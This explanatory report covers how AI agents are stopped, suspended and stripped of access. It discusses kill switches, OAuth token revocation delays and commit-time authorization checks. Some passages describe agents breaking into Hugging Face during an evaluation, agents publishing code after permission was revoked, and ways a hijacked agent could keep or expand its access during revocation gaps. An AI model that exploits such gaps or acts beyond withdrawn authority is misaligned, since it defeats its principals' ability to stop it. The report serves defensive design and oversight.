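### Resuming safely

Suspension keeps the agent's setup intact, but circumstances can change while the agent is blocked. Before the stop, Maria's agent may have prepared a coffee machine order at a price that has since gone up, or it may have submitted the order and never received the reply. If the agent resumes where it stopped, it could buy at the wrong price or buy twice. Buying twice is an easy mistake to make in LangGraph, which reruns a paused step.

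It is safer to restart by treating every pending action as a new proposal. While the block is still in place, the software checks with each service which actions took effect and removes those from the list. It then checks whether Maria's approval still covers each remaining action at its current price and to its current recipient, and sends back to her any that it doesn't cover. She lifts the block only after these steps.

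Services can make the first of these steps easier. Coinbase tells agents to give each payment for trading data a unique key and keep it. An agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through should try again with the same key, because a new key can put a second hold on the customer's money.

A principal can also restore authority in stages, as OpenAI has done on a far larger scale. After agents in one of its security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, and reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI reports that meeting its new security standards was very costly and greatly delayed its research. After another incident in September, it paused training of its most capable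 models, then resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

Most suspensions needn't be so disruptive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks all of an agent's work for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. A false stop therefore does little harm, but the user has to judge whether it was false, possibly after hours of work she didn't watch. For this reason, OpenAI also made the agent's actions easier for users to inspect.

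### Where three systems cut

In November 2026, three companies publicised stop controls that act at different points. OpenAI's Control Room cuts the company's research jobs off from the models they use. The AI Kill Switch from the security company CrowdStrike acts on agents inside a customer's organisation. Coinbase's auto-stop blocks trades at the exchange.

| System | What it cuts | Who or what triggers it | What can keep running |
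|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room | New model output for one research job | A person or an automatic monitor | The job's own code and anything it has already started |
| AI Kill Switch | The agent's execution at a gateway, its relaunch on chosen computers, and its access to the company network | An authorised administrator | The agent's process on the computer, until CrowdStrike adds a stop there |
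| Auto-stop | New trades | A loss larger than the customer's threshold | Research, existing positions and probably payments for data |

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for controlling jobs such as training experiments and evaluations. As ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains, each job first registers and receives an identifier that ties it to an approved safety case. The job includes this identifier in every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody stops the job, the check fails and the engine rejects the request.

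OpenAI put the stop check in its inference engines rather than in the code of each job. Researchers write the job code themselves and change it often, and according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI considered it unsuitable for a critical safety control. The engines are fewer and more uniform, so a check there covers every job that uses them. It doesn't cover engines that someone starts without it, so OpenAI continuously scans its infrastructure for those. The scheme also fails if a stopped job can register again under a new identifier.

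A stop takes up to 35 seconds. OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, says this is because the system caches permissions to cope with the number of requests. An engine can presumably reuse a recent permission for a short time, much like a lease. OpenAI wants to cut the delay to zero, which would probably require the engines to check every request afresh, or Control Room to notify them immediately when a job loses its permission.

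If Control Room goes down, the engines deny all requests until it is back. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that at the time of the announcement this applied to experiments with OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company planned to extend it to its other research within days. Control Room doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or build on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it serves to them.

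A 35-second stop would be a large improvement. Clubic reports that in the September incident, OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment. At Maria's rate of one write every 5 seconds, an agent could make 1,800 writes in that time and 7 in 35 seconds. But the only evidence for the 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and no independent body has published a check of it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it uses the system or how many of its stops follow false alarms.

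A stopped job's own code also keeps running. The job can't get new decisions from the model, but it may carry out one it has already received, and a script the model launched earlier can continue without further output from the model. If the agent has access to outside services, these last actions could be the most consequential.

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch is part of Falcon Guardian. When CrowdStrike (2026) introduced the product, it argued that the right place to control an agent is the endpoint, the computer on which the agent runs. The switch doesn't yet fully work there, because CrowdStrike announced that it stops an agent first at "the Gateway" and "soon on the endpoint". A gateway in such products is usually a checkpoint for an agent's traffic to models and tools, so the agent's process may keep running on the computer for now. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*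 also describes the endpoint stop as a planned next step.

The other two parts of the switch together prevent the restart that cancellation alone allows. One blocks the agent from starting again on a chosen computer or group of computers, and the other removes its access to the company network. Both depend on the administrator choosing the right computers, because a copy of the agent elsewhere could continue.

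Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the harder problem is knowing which agent to stop, and in time. Mitiga has its own products to sell, but he has a point. A person has to press the switch, and may not notice that anything is wrong. In January the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asked 418 IT and security professionals how they handle agents that exceed their task. Only 11% had an automatic block, while 38% relied on human approval and 24% only logged the action, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. Where a firm only logs the action, the agent continues until someone reads the log. If the staff who read it work a 40-hour week, nobody is there to press the switch 76% of the time, however reliable the software is.

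The survey covers what firms do and doesn't show how many agent products have a stop control. Security vendors now offer many such controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several, including one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to specific tools, and one from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score drops too low. The product descriptions are short and include no test results.

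Coinbase's auto-stop works without anyone watching. If a customer sets a threshold of 5% on a portfolio of $10,000, the agent stops placing trades once the portfolio falls below $9,500. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) quotes the company's promise that trading stays off until the customer turns it back on.

A loss is a crude sign of misbehaviour, though. A fall in the market can halt an agent that has done nothing wrong, while an agent that buys the wrong asset at a fair price may not trigger the stop. The customer can cover some of these cases with Coinbase's two other limits, which cap the size of each order and the total over 24 hours. She can also give the agent a separate portfolio that holds only what she is willing to lose.

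Auto-stop also leaves the customer's existing positions open, so she can keep losing money after it triggers. The agent can probably keep paying for trading data too, because Coinbase treats those payments separately from trades. Each payment can be up to 5 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar per unit, and is irreversible once it settles. At one payment every 5 seconds, that could total up to 3,600 USDC an hour, although Coinbase notes that other spending controls may apply. The customer has to revoke the agent's connection to end all of this at once.

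Neither Coinbase nor CrowdStrike can do the same at another firm's service. If a company uses the AI Kill Switch on an agent that holds a token for an outside mail provider, a copy of the agent on a computer outside the company's network could still use it to send mail.

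## How does a service withdraw an agent's access, and how fast?

An agent's token for a mail account stops working only when the mail provider refuses it. Providers that use OAuth usually have a settings page listing the programs with access to an account, with a button to remove each one. When Maria presses the button beside her agent's name, four things should happen:

1. The provider records that Maria has withdrawn the grant.
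2. Its authorisation server voids the refresh token, so the agent can't renew its access.
3. The servers that handle mail receive the change, or look it up when the next request arrives.
4. The agent sends a request with its access token, and the mail service refuses it.

The agent may disappear from Maria's list at step 1, but the revocation delay lasts until every mail server would refuse the token. Services differ mostly in how they carry out step 3.

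### What the revocation standard requires

The OAuth standard for revoking tokens, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), is written for programs rather than for people like Maria. It defines an address on the authorisation server to which a program sends a token it no longer needs. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then voids it.

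A "disconnect" button in the agent's app may well work this way, in which case it works only if the app sends the request. The button on the mail provider's site doesn't depend on the agent's software, so Maria should use that one if she no longer trusts the agent.

Under the standard, a server must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the ability to revoke access tokens is only recommended. When a server that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke all access tokens from the same grant. If the server can revoke only refresh tokens, the agent can keep using the access token it already has. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that some servers may apply a revocation later than others.

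The server returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for a string that was never a valid token, so an app that sends the wrong string gets no error. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the app has to assume that the token still exists and try again.

Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* documents a revoke button in a product that gives outside agents access to a company's data tools. An administrator can revoke one user's connection, which that user can restore by approving the agent again, or revoke the whole client, which cuts off everyone who connects through it. After a client is revoked, its existing tokens stop working "at the next validation", but Elastic gives no figure for how soon that is. Removing a departing employee from the company's login system doesn't revoke the employee's connections, so someone has to revoke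 them separately.

### Why a withdrawn token may still work

Some access tokens are random strings that mean nothing until the service looks them up at the authorisation server. The service finds out that a token has been revoked when it does the lookup.

Other tokens are self-contained. They list the agent's permissions and an expiry time, and carry the authorisation server's cryptographic signature. The service checks the signature with a public key, reads the expiry time and decides without contacting anyone. This is fast, and it works even when the authorisation server is down. But the token doesn't change when Maria withdraws her grant. Its signature is still valid, so the service keeps accepting it until it expires.

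Microsoft's login system, Entra, issues self-contained tokens. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security firm ERNW, an access token may keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. Entra can shorten this delay with pushed events, but only for some services.

Okta, which sells login and access management to companies, documents similar behaviour in what it calls a kill switch for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. An administrator who stops after the third step may reasonably believe the agent is off while it continues to work.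 Nothing triggers the switch automatically, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

### How much can the agent do in the meantime?

Suppose Maria's agent writes once every 5 seconds, using a 10-minute token that the service checks by itself. After Maria revokes access, the agent can make up to 120 more writes. The average is 60, because she is equally likely to revoke access at any point in the token's life.

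Delays can also add up. Suppose the provider runs several authorisation servers and one of them receives the revocation a minute late. The agent could renew its token there just before the revocation arrives and keep its access for another 10 minutes. The total delay is then 11 minutes, enough for 132 writes.

The table compares the main remedies for Maria's case.

| Remedy | Further writes | Main cost | If the authorisation server is unreachable |
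|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute tokens | Up to 120 | Regular renewals | Agents stop as their tokens expire |
| Query to the authorisation server, with answers reused for 30 seconds | Up to 6 | Extra traffic | The service must refuse the action or allow it unchecked |
| Query at every write | Only those past their commit point, if the check is part of the write | One query per write | The service must refuse the action or allow it unchecked |
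| Pushed events | About 2 to 60 at the speeds measured for Microsoft's main services | Both sides have to support them | The service accepts the token until it expires |
| Gateway in front of the service | Only those it has already forwarded | An extra step for all traffic | The gateway can still block agents on its own list |

### Shorter tokens

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens that delegate a user's authority. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and reports that they made its products less reliable and less pleasant to use "without eliminating risks".

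Both positions are reasonable. With a 30-second token, Maria's agent could make at most 6 more writes, but it would have to renew the token 2,880 times a day, and a half-minute outage of the authorisation server would stop every agent. Microsoft's experience came from products such as Outlook, where an interruption annoys a person in the middle of their work, but an agent that compares prices overnight can wait.

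A token can also expire after a number of uses. In the preprint *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, argues that time limits suit people better than agents because a faster agent can do more damage before the token expires. At one write every 5 seconds, Maria's agent could make at most 6 more writes with either a 30-second token or a 6-write token. At 10 writes a second, the 30-second token would allow 300 writes, while the 6-write token would still allow 6.

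Parakhin compared time limits and operation limits in a simulation. At 100 operations per time step, a token valid for 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, and a credential limited to 50 operations allowed 50. The results mostly follow from the arithmetic built into the simulation, and don't show how a real service would perform. The operation limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with one credential for mail and another for shopping can use up both limits. If several servers accept the same credential, they need to share a count of its operations, which brings back some of the traffic that self-contained tokens avoid.

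### Asking the issuer each time

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the standard also known as RFC 7662, defines how a service can check a token's current status. The service sends the token to the authorisation server, which replies that it is active or inactive. For an inactive token, the reply shouldn't include the reason, so the mail service can't use it to show Maria whether her revocation took effect or the token had expired.

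A service may cache the result of a token check and reuse it. With a 30-second cache, an agent that writes every 5 seconds can make up to 6 more writes after Maria's order if its token was checked just before. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn this caching off, but that doing so increases traffic. For a million such agents, the service would make 200,000 queries a second without the cache, compared with about 33,000 with it.

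Sources disagree on whether checking a token on every request is practical. Entra doesn't support introspection. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra query for every request would be too expensive and wouldn't scale. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a preprint, considers the extra delay acceptable in most cases in return for fast revocation.

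Microsoft's objection is much weaker if the service queries only before consequential actions. Agents read far more than they write, and reads can rely on a cached answer. If a query takes 50 milliseconds, the delay adds only 1% to the 5 seconds between writes by Maria's agent.

An outage of the authorisation server is harder to handle, because the service must either refuse requests it can't check (fail closed) or allow them (fail open). As with leases, it could refuse only consequential actions and still allow reads.

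### Pushed events

A service can avoid constant queries if the authorisation server notifies it of changes. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between organisations. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which builds on it, defines events such as the end of a user's session. The authorisation server sends a signed event, and the service stores it and from then on rejects the tokens it covers, even if they haven't expired.

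Microsoft uses a version of this for Entra. After an event, the service refuses the old token and sends the program back to Entra, which checks the account again and may ask the user to log in. An agent can't complete that login without the user's password or an open session.

The events that Microsoft lists, such as disabling a user account, changing its password or revoking all its refresh tokens, affect the whole account. None of them removes a single agent without affecting the user's own access. An agent with its own identity in Entra is easier to cut off. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to mail, files and other data, can now reject such an identity within minutes of an administrator disabling it. The agent's software has to request a token that supports this, and the feature has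 licensing limits.

ERNW obtained tokens for 780 of Microsoft's own services and could inspect 740 of them, of which only 33 supported pushed events. Those without support included services for managing cloud resources and storing secrets. Even when a service supports pushed events, the program that requests a token chooses whether they can revoke it. Microsoft's own programs often requested tokens that pushed events can't revoke. A hijacked agent could do the same to keep its access longer.

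Pushed events also encourage longer token lifetimes. Microsoft allows up to 28 hours for tokens that events can revoke, because it no longer treats a short expiry as the main protection. ERNW saw the longer lifetime at 7 of the 33 services. If an event never arrives, Maria's agent could make up to 20,160 writes in 28 hours, compared with 720 on an ordinary one-hour token. ERNW found that administrators can restore a lifetime of 60–90 minutes with a setting that controls how often users must log in.

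A revocation event can also arrive without having any effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent revocation events to two receivers. Each receiver had to pass the events on to four gateways, which admitted or blocked an agent's calls. The researchers then cut only the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each event, so from Keycloak's side the delivery had succeeded.

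Of 225 test calls, all 112 that went through the second receiver's gateways took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separately built copy of the system. When the link was working, no calls got through. The researchers had decided in advance to send 112 calls through those gateways, so the result isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. But it shows that an acknowledgement can't prove that a revocation was enforced, since Keycloak received the same acknowledgement whether or not the link worked.

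Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, which chose its own actions in ten file and database tasks. The gateways blocked all 31 of the agent's later calls when the revocation had reached them. When the revocation had reached only storage, the gateways let through 344 calls, which made 145 changes.

The paper therefore counts a revocation as complete only after every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed that it blocks the agent, and separate records show that none of the agent's later actions took effect. A service should wait at least for the gateways' confirmations before it shows Maria "access removed", although a gateway could still be missing from the list.

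### A gateway in front of the service

A gateway can also enforce revocation by itself. The agent sends every request to the gateway, which checks the agent's authority and forwards permitted requests with a credential that the agent never sees. To revoke access, the principal or an administrator removes the agent from the gateway's list. The service doesn't have to change anything, so this works even when its own revocation is slow.

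Revoking access at a gateway works only if the agent can't go around it, for example with the service's own token. A single gateway can apply a revocation almost at once, but a large company will probably run several and must send the change to all of them, as in the Keycloak test.

A gateway slightly delays every request, and if it fails, all agents using it stop. The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless says that gateways for highly capable agents must fail closed, with a planned fallback such as having a person approve each action. A company can run a gateway for its staff, but Maria would need somebody to run one for her. If the agent's developer ran it, she would depend on that developer to stop its own agent.

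### Published delays

Large services publish little about how long revocation takes, and none of the figures here is a contractual commitment. Microsoft, which comes closest to making one, aims to respond in near real time to events such as a disabled account. It warns that delays can reach 15 minutes, long enough for Maria's agent to make 180 writes.

Outside researchers have measured some delays. The Microsoft figures in the table come from ERNW. The others come from *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026). Leon tested Google's credentials on behalf of the security company Aikido and cites an earlier researcher's result for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

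| Service or credential | Delay | Writes possible at one every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access keys | About 4 seconds | Up to 1 |
| Google service account keys | About 5 seconds | About 1 |
| SharePoint Online and Microsoft Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | 2 to 8 |
| Newer Gemini API keys | About 1 minute | About 12 |
| Exchange Online | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 60 |
| Standard Google API keys | About 8 to 23 minutes | About 96 to 276 |

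These are small samples. ERNW took three measurements for each combination of service and event, and Leon ran ten trials on the standard Google keys and found a median delay of about 16 minutes. Google also accepted the deleted keys inconsistently. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. A refused request therefore didn't show that the key had stopped working, and an agent that tried again might get through.

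Google told users in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests. It first closed Leon's report as something it wouldn't fix, then reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon advises assuming that deleting such a key takes 30 minutes and watching the key's use during that time. Google's other credentials stop working much sooner, which suggests that the long delay is a design choice and not an unavoidable result of the company's size.

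Removing some of an agent's permissions can take longer than removing all of its access. Microsoft says that changes to group membership, a common way to grant permissions, may take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, and recommends revoking the user's sessions if the change is urgent. Restoring access can also be slow. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, the change typically takes 15 minutes to take effect in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. An agent blocked by mistake may therefore stay blocked for longer than the administrator expects.

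### What token revocation misses

Revoking the mail token doesn't affect the other ways Maria's agent can act for her, so she has to deal with each of them separately. She should cut off its mail access first, because an agent that can read her inbox can reset her shop password. If the provider uses 10-minute tokens, the agent could still read a reset email for up to 10 minutes after she revokes access, so she should check for one once that time has passed.

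If the agent knows her shop password, she has to change it and then sign out all existing sessions, because some services leave them open after a password change. She also has to keep the new password out of places the agent can read, such as a notes file on the same computer or a password manager it can open.

A site usually identifies a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser. The cookie may stay valid after the window is closed, and a copy may work on another computer. Maria therefore needs to use the shop's option to sign out everywhere, preferably from a device the agent can't use. This also signs her out, and she shouldn't log in again in the browser the agent uses. If the shop has no such option, changing her password may end the sessions, but she would have to test this or ask the shop.

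An API key is a fixed string that a program presents instead of a token. It often has no expiry date, and any copy of it works, so deleting it from the agent's settings isn't enough. The owner has to delete it at the service that issued it and give new keys to any other programs that used it. This is much less disruptive if the agent had its own key. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends API keys only for simple, low-risk requests.

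If the agent has Maria's card number, she has to ask her bank to block the card. If the card is also stored in her shop account, she should remove it there, because anyone logged in may be able to pay with it without seeing the number. Blocking the card may not prevent this, because card networks can pass a replacement card's details to shops that keep the old one on file.

Finally, the agent may have used its access to create more access. The researcher Leon cites on AWS found that a deleted key could still create new credentials in the 4 seconds before it stopped working. At Maria's rate, that allows one write, which is enough if it creates a credential with no expiry date. After any revocation, she should check each account for keys, connected apps, mail forwarding rules and login methods that she didn't add, and remove them.

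## How can revocation take effect before the next consequential action?

Suppose the shop learns of Maria's revocation at once, with no old token left to expire. Her agent may still get one more order through, because services usually check authority at one moment and act on it at a later one. The coffee machine order could go like this:

| Time | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| 21:04:10.000 | Checks the agent's authority and finds it valid |
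| 21:04:10.020 | Records Maria's revocation |
| 21:04:10.050 | Records the order |

The order takes effect 30 milliseconds after the revocation, even though the shop checked and got the right answer. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A second check at 21:04:10.040 would catch this revocation but miss one that arrived at 21:04:10.045. More checks shorten the gap between the check and the write, but they can't close it while the two remain separate steps.

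If the agent writes once every 5 seconds and Maria revokes at a random moment, her revocation has a 1% chance of landing in a 50-millisecond gap. But an agent that reads an approval, spends 4 seconds composing the order and then submits it without a new check leaves the gap open for 4 of every 5 seconds, which raises the chance to 80%. People also don't revoke at random moments. Maria is most likely to revoke when she sees what the agent is about to do, which is when the gap is open.

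### Checking and writing in one step

Databases have long had a remedy, which is to make the check and the write a single indivisible (or "atomic") step. One way is to use a lock:

1. The shop locks the record of the agent's authority.
2. It reads the record and refuses the order if Maria has revoked the authority.
3. Otherwise, it records the order.
4. It releases the lock.

Maria's revocation changes the same record, so it needs the same lock. If it arrives during step 2 or 3, it waits a few milliseconds until the shop has finished. If the revocation gets the lock first, the shop refuses the order. If the order gets it first, the agent still had authority when it bought the machine. Santos-Grueiro tested LangGraph with and without a lock, using a withdrawal that arrived between the check and the write. With the lock, the withdrawal had to wait. Without it, the write went through after the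 withdrawal.

A revision number can do the same job as a lock. The shop gives the authority record a number that goes up with every change, and the database accepts the order only if the number hasn't changed since the shop read it. The database has to check the number and record the order in one operation.

Either method makes a revocation take effect as soon as the shop records it, which may be some time after Maria presses the button. The check also has to read the record that her revocation changes, because locking a cached copy doesn't update it.

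### What has to hold at the commit point

A revocation is only one of the reasons an approval may no longer cover an action. Santos-Grueiro calls the full requirement commit-time authorization. His preprint listed four conditions in July 2026, and a later revision has five. For the coffee machine, they would be:

- **A live grant.** Maria has approved the purchase, and her approval has neither expired nor been withdrawn.
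- **Current facts.** The facts behind her approval, such as the price, haven't changed.
- **Completed dependencies.** Anything that had to happen first has happened. For example, the shop has accepted the return of her old machine.
- **Exact-effect binding.** Her approval covers this operation, target and content, such as one machine of this model sent to her home.
- **An eligible path.** The line of work that led to the order is still in use. If the agent prepared orders at two shops and Maria chose the other one, this order is no longer eligible.

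All five conditions must hold for the same justification, meaning one approval together with the facts it depends on. Santos-Grueiro shows why with the example of a support ticket that is now at version 8 and has two approvals for the same change.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No, the approver withdrew it |
| Which version of the ticket does it cover? | 7 | 8 |
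| Is that version current? | No | Yes |

A poorly designed service might check separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval covers the current version. Approval 3 would pass the first check and approval 4 the second, even though nobody currently approves of the change. Approval 3 was for a version that no longer exists, and the person who gave approval 4 has withdrawn it.

The mistake is easy to see in logical notation. Write *C*₁(*J*) to *C*₅(*J*) for the statements that justification *J* meets each of the five conditions. The service should require

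∃*J*: *C*₁(*J*) ∧ *C*₂(*J*) ∧ *C*₃(*J*) ∧ *C*₄(*J*) ∧ *C*₅(*J*)

The careless service requires only that each condition *C*ᵢ hold for some *J*, which may differ from one condition to the next.

Santos-Grueiro constructed this case in LangChain, a widely used agent framework. His checker rejected the change when it required a single justification and allowed it when he removed that requirement. The requirement took only 7 lines of code. He found no real incident of this kind, though.

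The same rule lets an action go ahead when one approval is gone, as long as another still covers it completely. This makes sense in a company where either of two managers can approve a change. But if Maria's partner has also approved the coffee machine, the shop could still accept the order after she withdraws her own approval. To stop the agent altogether, she has to revoke the delegated authority that both approvals depend on.

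### When approvals and data have different owners

A lock works when one system holds both the approval and the data. In many companies, one service records approvals and another holds the tickets. The ticket service can check whether an approval is still valid, but the approval may be revoked between that check and the write.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation:

1. The agent's software asks the approval service for permission to make one exact change.
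2. The approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation. This states the change, the version of the ticket, an expiry time and a number that the service has never used before.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation, marks its number as used and makes the change, all in one indivisible step.

The agent can't use the reservation twice or for a different change, but until the reservation expires, the agent can still use it after the principal withdraws the approval. In a test with simulated time, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was valid until tick 12, and the approver withdrew the approval at tick 11. The ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

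If a reservation lasts *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the agent can use it for at most *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. A 10-second reservation with clocks accurate to half a second could therefore remain usable for up to 11 seconds after a revocation. To make revocation immediate, the services would have to make reservations revocable or commit the change together.

Shorter reservations reduce this delay but may expire before the agent can use them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 16 clients sending requests at once to services on cloud machines in the same zone. About 96% of requests to change separate records succeeded with a 100-millisecond reservation, and at least 99.69% succeeded in every repetition with a 300-millisecond one. But when a single desktop program ran all 16 clients, using a reservation typically took 342 milliseconds, so almost no requests succeeded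 with a 100-millisecond reservation. Software should request a reservation only after the model has chosen the action, because the reservation could otherwise expire while the model is still choosing.

Each reservation allows a single write, but an agent that collects 50 just before a revocation could still use all 50 before they expire. The approval service can prevent this by issuing reservations one at a time.

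Another design, CONTINUITY, checks again for a withdrawal when the agent uses its permit, so it would refuse the action at tick 12. But when Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's published code, the code accepted a permit for version 7 of a ticket that had reached version 8. His own design refuses that write. To catch both withdrawals and outdated versions, a service would need to combine the two checks.

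### Which defences stop a revoked action?

Santos-Grueiro compared five defences in a system with separate approval and ticket services. Five models each prepared a change to a ticket, and the approver then withdrew the approval while the ticket stayed the same. The withdrawal came before any final check in the "early" case and just after the first check had passed in the "late" case.

| Defence | Early withdrawal | Late withdrawal |
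|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Check of the ticket's version, in one step with the write | Change applied | Change applied |
| Check of both services by the client | Change refused | Change applied |
| Staged check of both services, separate from the write | Change refused | Change applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Change refused | Change refused |

Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate searches for a complete justification before a write. All five defences also allowed the change when the approval was still valid, and when a new approval had replaced the old one.

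The second row is the most useful for people who run online services. Many services already support conditional requests, which change a record only if its version is still the one the sender last saw. The service makes the check and the change in one indivisible step, but it checks the record's version rather than the approval. Withdrawing the approval didn't change the ticket, so the condition still held.

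Each cell of the table had the same result in all 15 runs, because the models had prepared the change before the withdrawal and the defence alone determined what happened next. The 300 runs therefore show that the mechanisms behave as designed, but provide little evidence of how often real services fail. The late withdrawal always came before the approval service had issued a reservation. If it had come afterwards, the last row would also have shown a change applied.

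A second comparison used three systems that each held their own approvals and data. Each defence faced 12 writes that it should allow and 12 that it should refuse. With no defence, all 12 unauthorised writes went through. A separate recheck of the data still let 9 through. The two defences that ran the full check in the same step as the write let none through. One of them didn't use CommitGate, so a shop doesn't need the program if it builds the full check into its own database. CommitGate mainly adds early refusals and clearer reasons for them, such as which piece of evidence is missing.

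### Publishing code after a revocation

The most realistic of these tests involved OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix two old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library, test the fix and publish it. A release service outside the agent's control governed publication. In some runs, the owner of the release withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval, and the agent received no notice.

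GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did four runs in which the release service checked that the code was in the expected state but not whether permission to publish it had been revoked. All 12 publications went through despite the revocation. In another 12 runs, the service checked permission in the same step as the publication, and nothing was published after its permission had been revoked. The check also allowed all 12 publications that had permission.

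None of these agents checked the status of its permission before first trying to publish. The code passed its tests in every case, including the unauthorised ones, so a reviewer who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

The agents could still publish their work after a refusal. Their instructions told them to use a staging area, for which they had separate permission, if they lost permission for production. They did this in 11 of the 12 runs with a protected service and an unannounced revocation, and stopped in the other. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

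### A test that rewards the wrong behaviour

In the three adapted τ-bench tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation), the customer's permission is revoked just before the agent's first change. When the service did not check permission, the five models still made the change in 13 of 15 runs, and τ-bench gave all 13 full marks. When the service checked permission in the same step as the change, the models did not make the change in any run.

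The unprotected system gets 13 out of 15 under τ-bench's scoring, and the protected one gets 0. A developer choosing by this score would remove the check. When permission stayed in place, the protected system succeeded in 13 of 15 runs and the unprotected one in 11, so the check didn't make the models worse at permitted work.

### Delays and needless refusals

The check is unlikely to add enough delay to justify leaving it out. CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical check, compared with a simpler program that made the same decisions. The whole sequence of check, reservation and write typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, or about 1% of the 5 seconds between writes by Maria's agent. The services ran on one desktop or in one cloud zone, and the delay would be longer between distant data centres.

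Needless refusals could be a bigger problem. If an approval is tied to a particular version of a whole ticket, an unrelated comment invalidates it. In one set of tests, checks tied to any change in the service refused all 6 harmful cases, but also all 9 harmless ones. Checks tied only to the facts that mattered for the action refused the same 6 and allowed all 9 harmless cases. The designer therefore has to decide which facts an approval depends on, since checking too many blocks good actions and checking too few lets bad ones through.

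Agents can also invalidate their own approvals. In a LangChain test, all five models requested two changes to a ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain without the protected service still made the second change, while the protected service refused it. The models could ask for a new approval, and most did.

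The evidence for commit-time authorization comes almost entirely from its inventor. He used a proof-checking program to prove that an indivisible check prevents unauthorised writes, but only in a simplified model and only if no write bypasses the check. The proof doesn't cover the software he tested. He also reports that a rival preprint rebuilt an earlier version of his design and found that 44.5% of its commits were invalid. He attributes this to the rebuilt version using a different policy and final check, and to the tests covering additional properties. An independent test of the current version would be valuable.

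### Failures in products people use

Agent products have had similar problems outside the laboratory. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories, from three products, in which the product did something that an approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, while in the other 5 something changed between approval and execution. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that checking for revocation at the last moment isn't enough unless the service also checks that the action is exactly what the person approved.

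The vendors have fixed all 17, usually by adding a check of one fact. Frameworks have also begun to add such checks. For example, the OpenAI Agents SDK ties an approval to the exact arguments of a call and looks up the approval again when the tool runs. This protects against changed arguments, but not against a ticket that has changed since the approval.

### Holding actions outside the framework

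Most services don't yet check an agent's approvals when they commit an action, so developers may want a gate they can install themselves. *Stop Means Stop*, which found that agent frameworks let actions through during approval pauses, offers one called SoundGate. It is a small program that runs separately from the framework. A wrapper around each tool requests permission from SoundGate and performs the action only if SoundGate returns "release".

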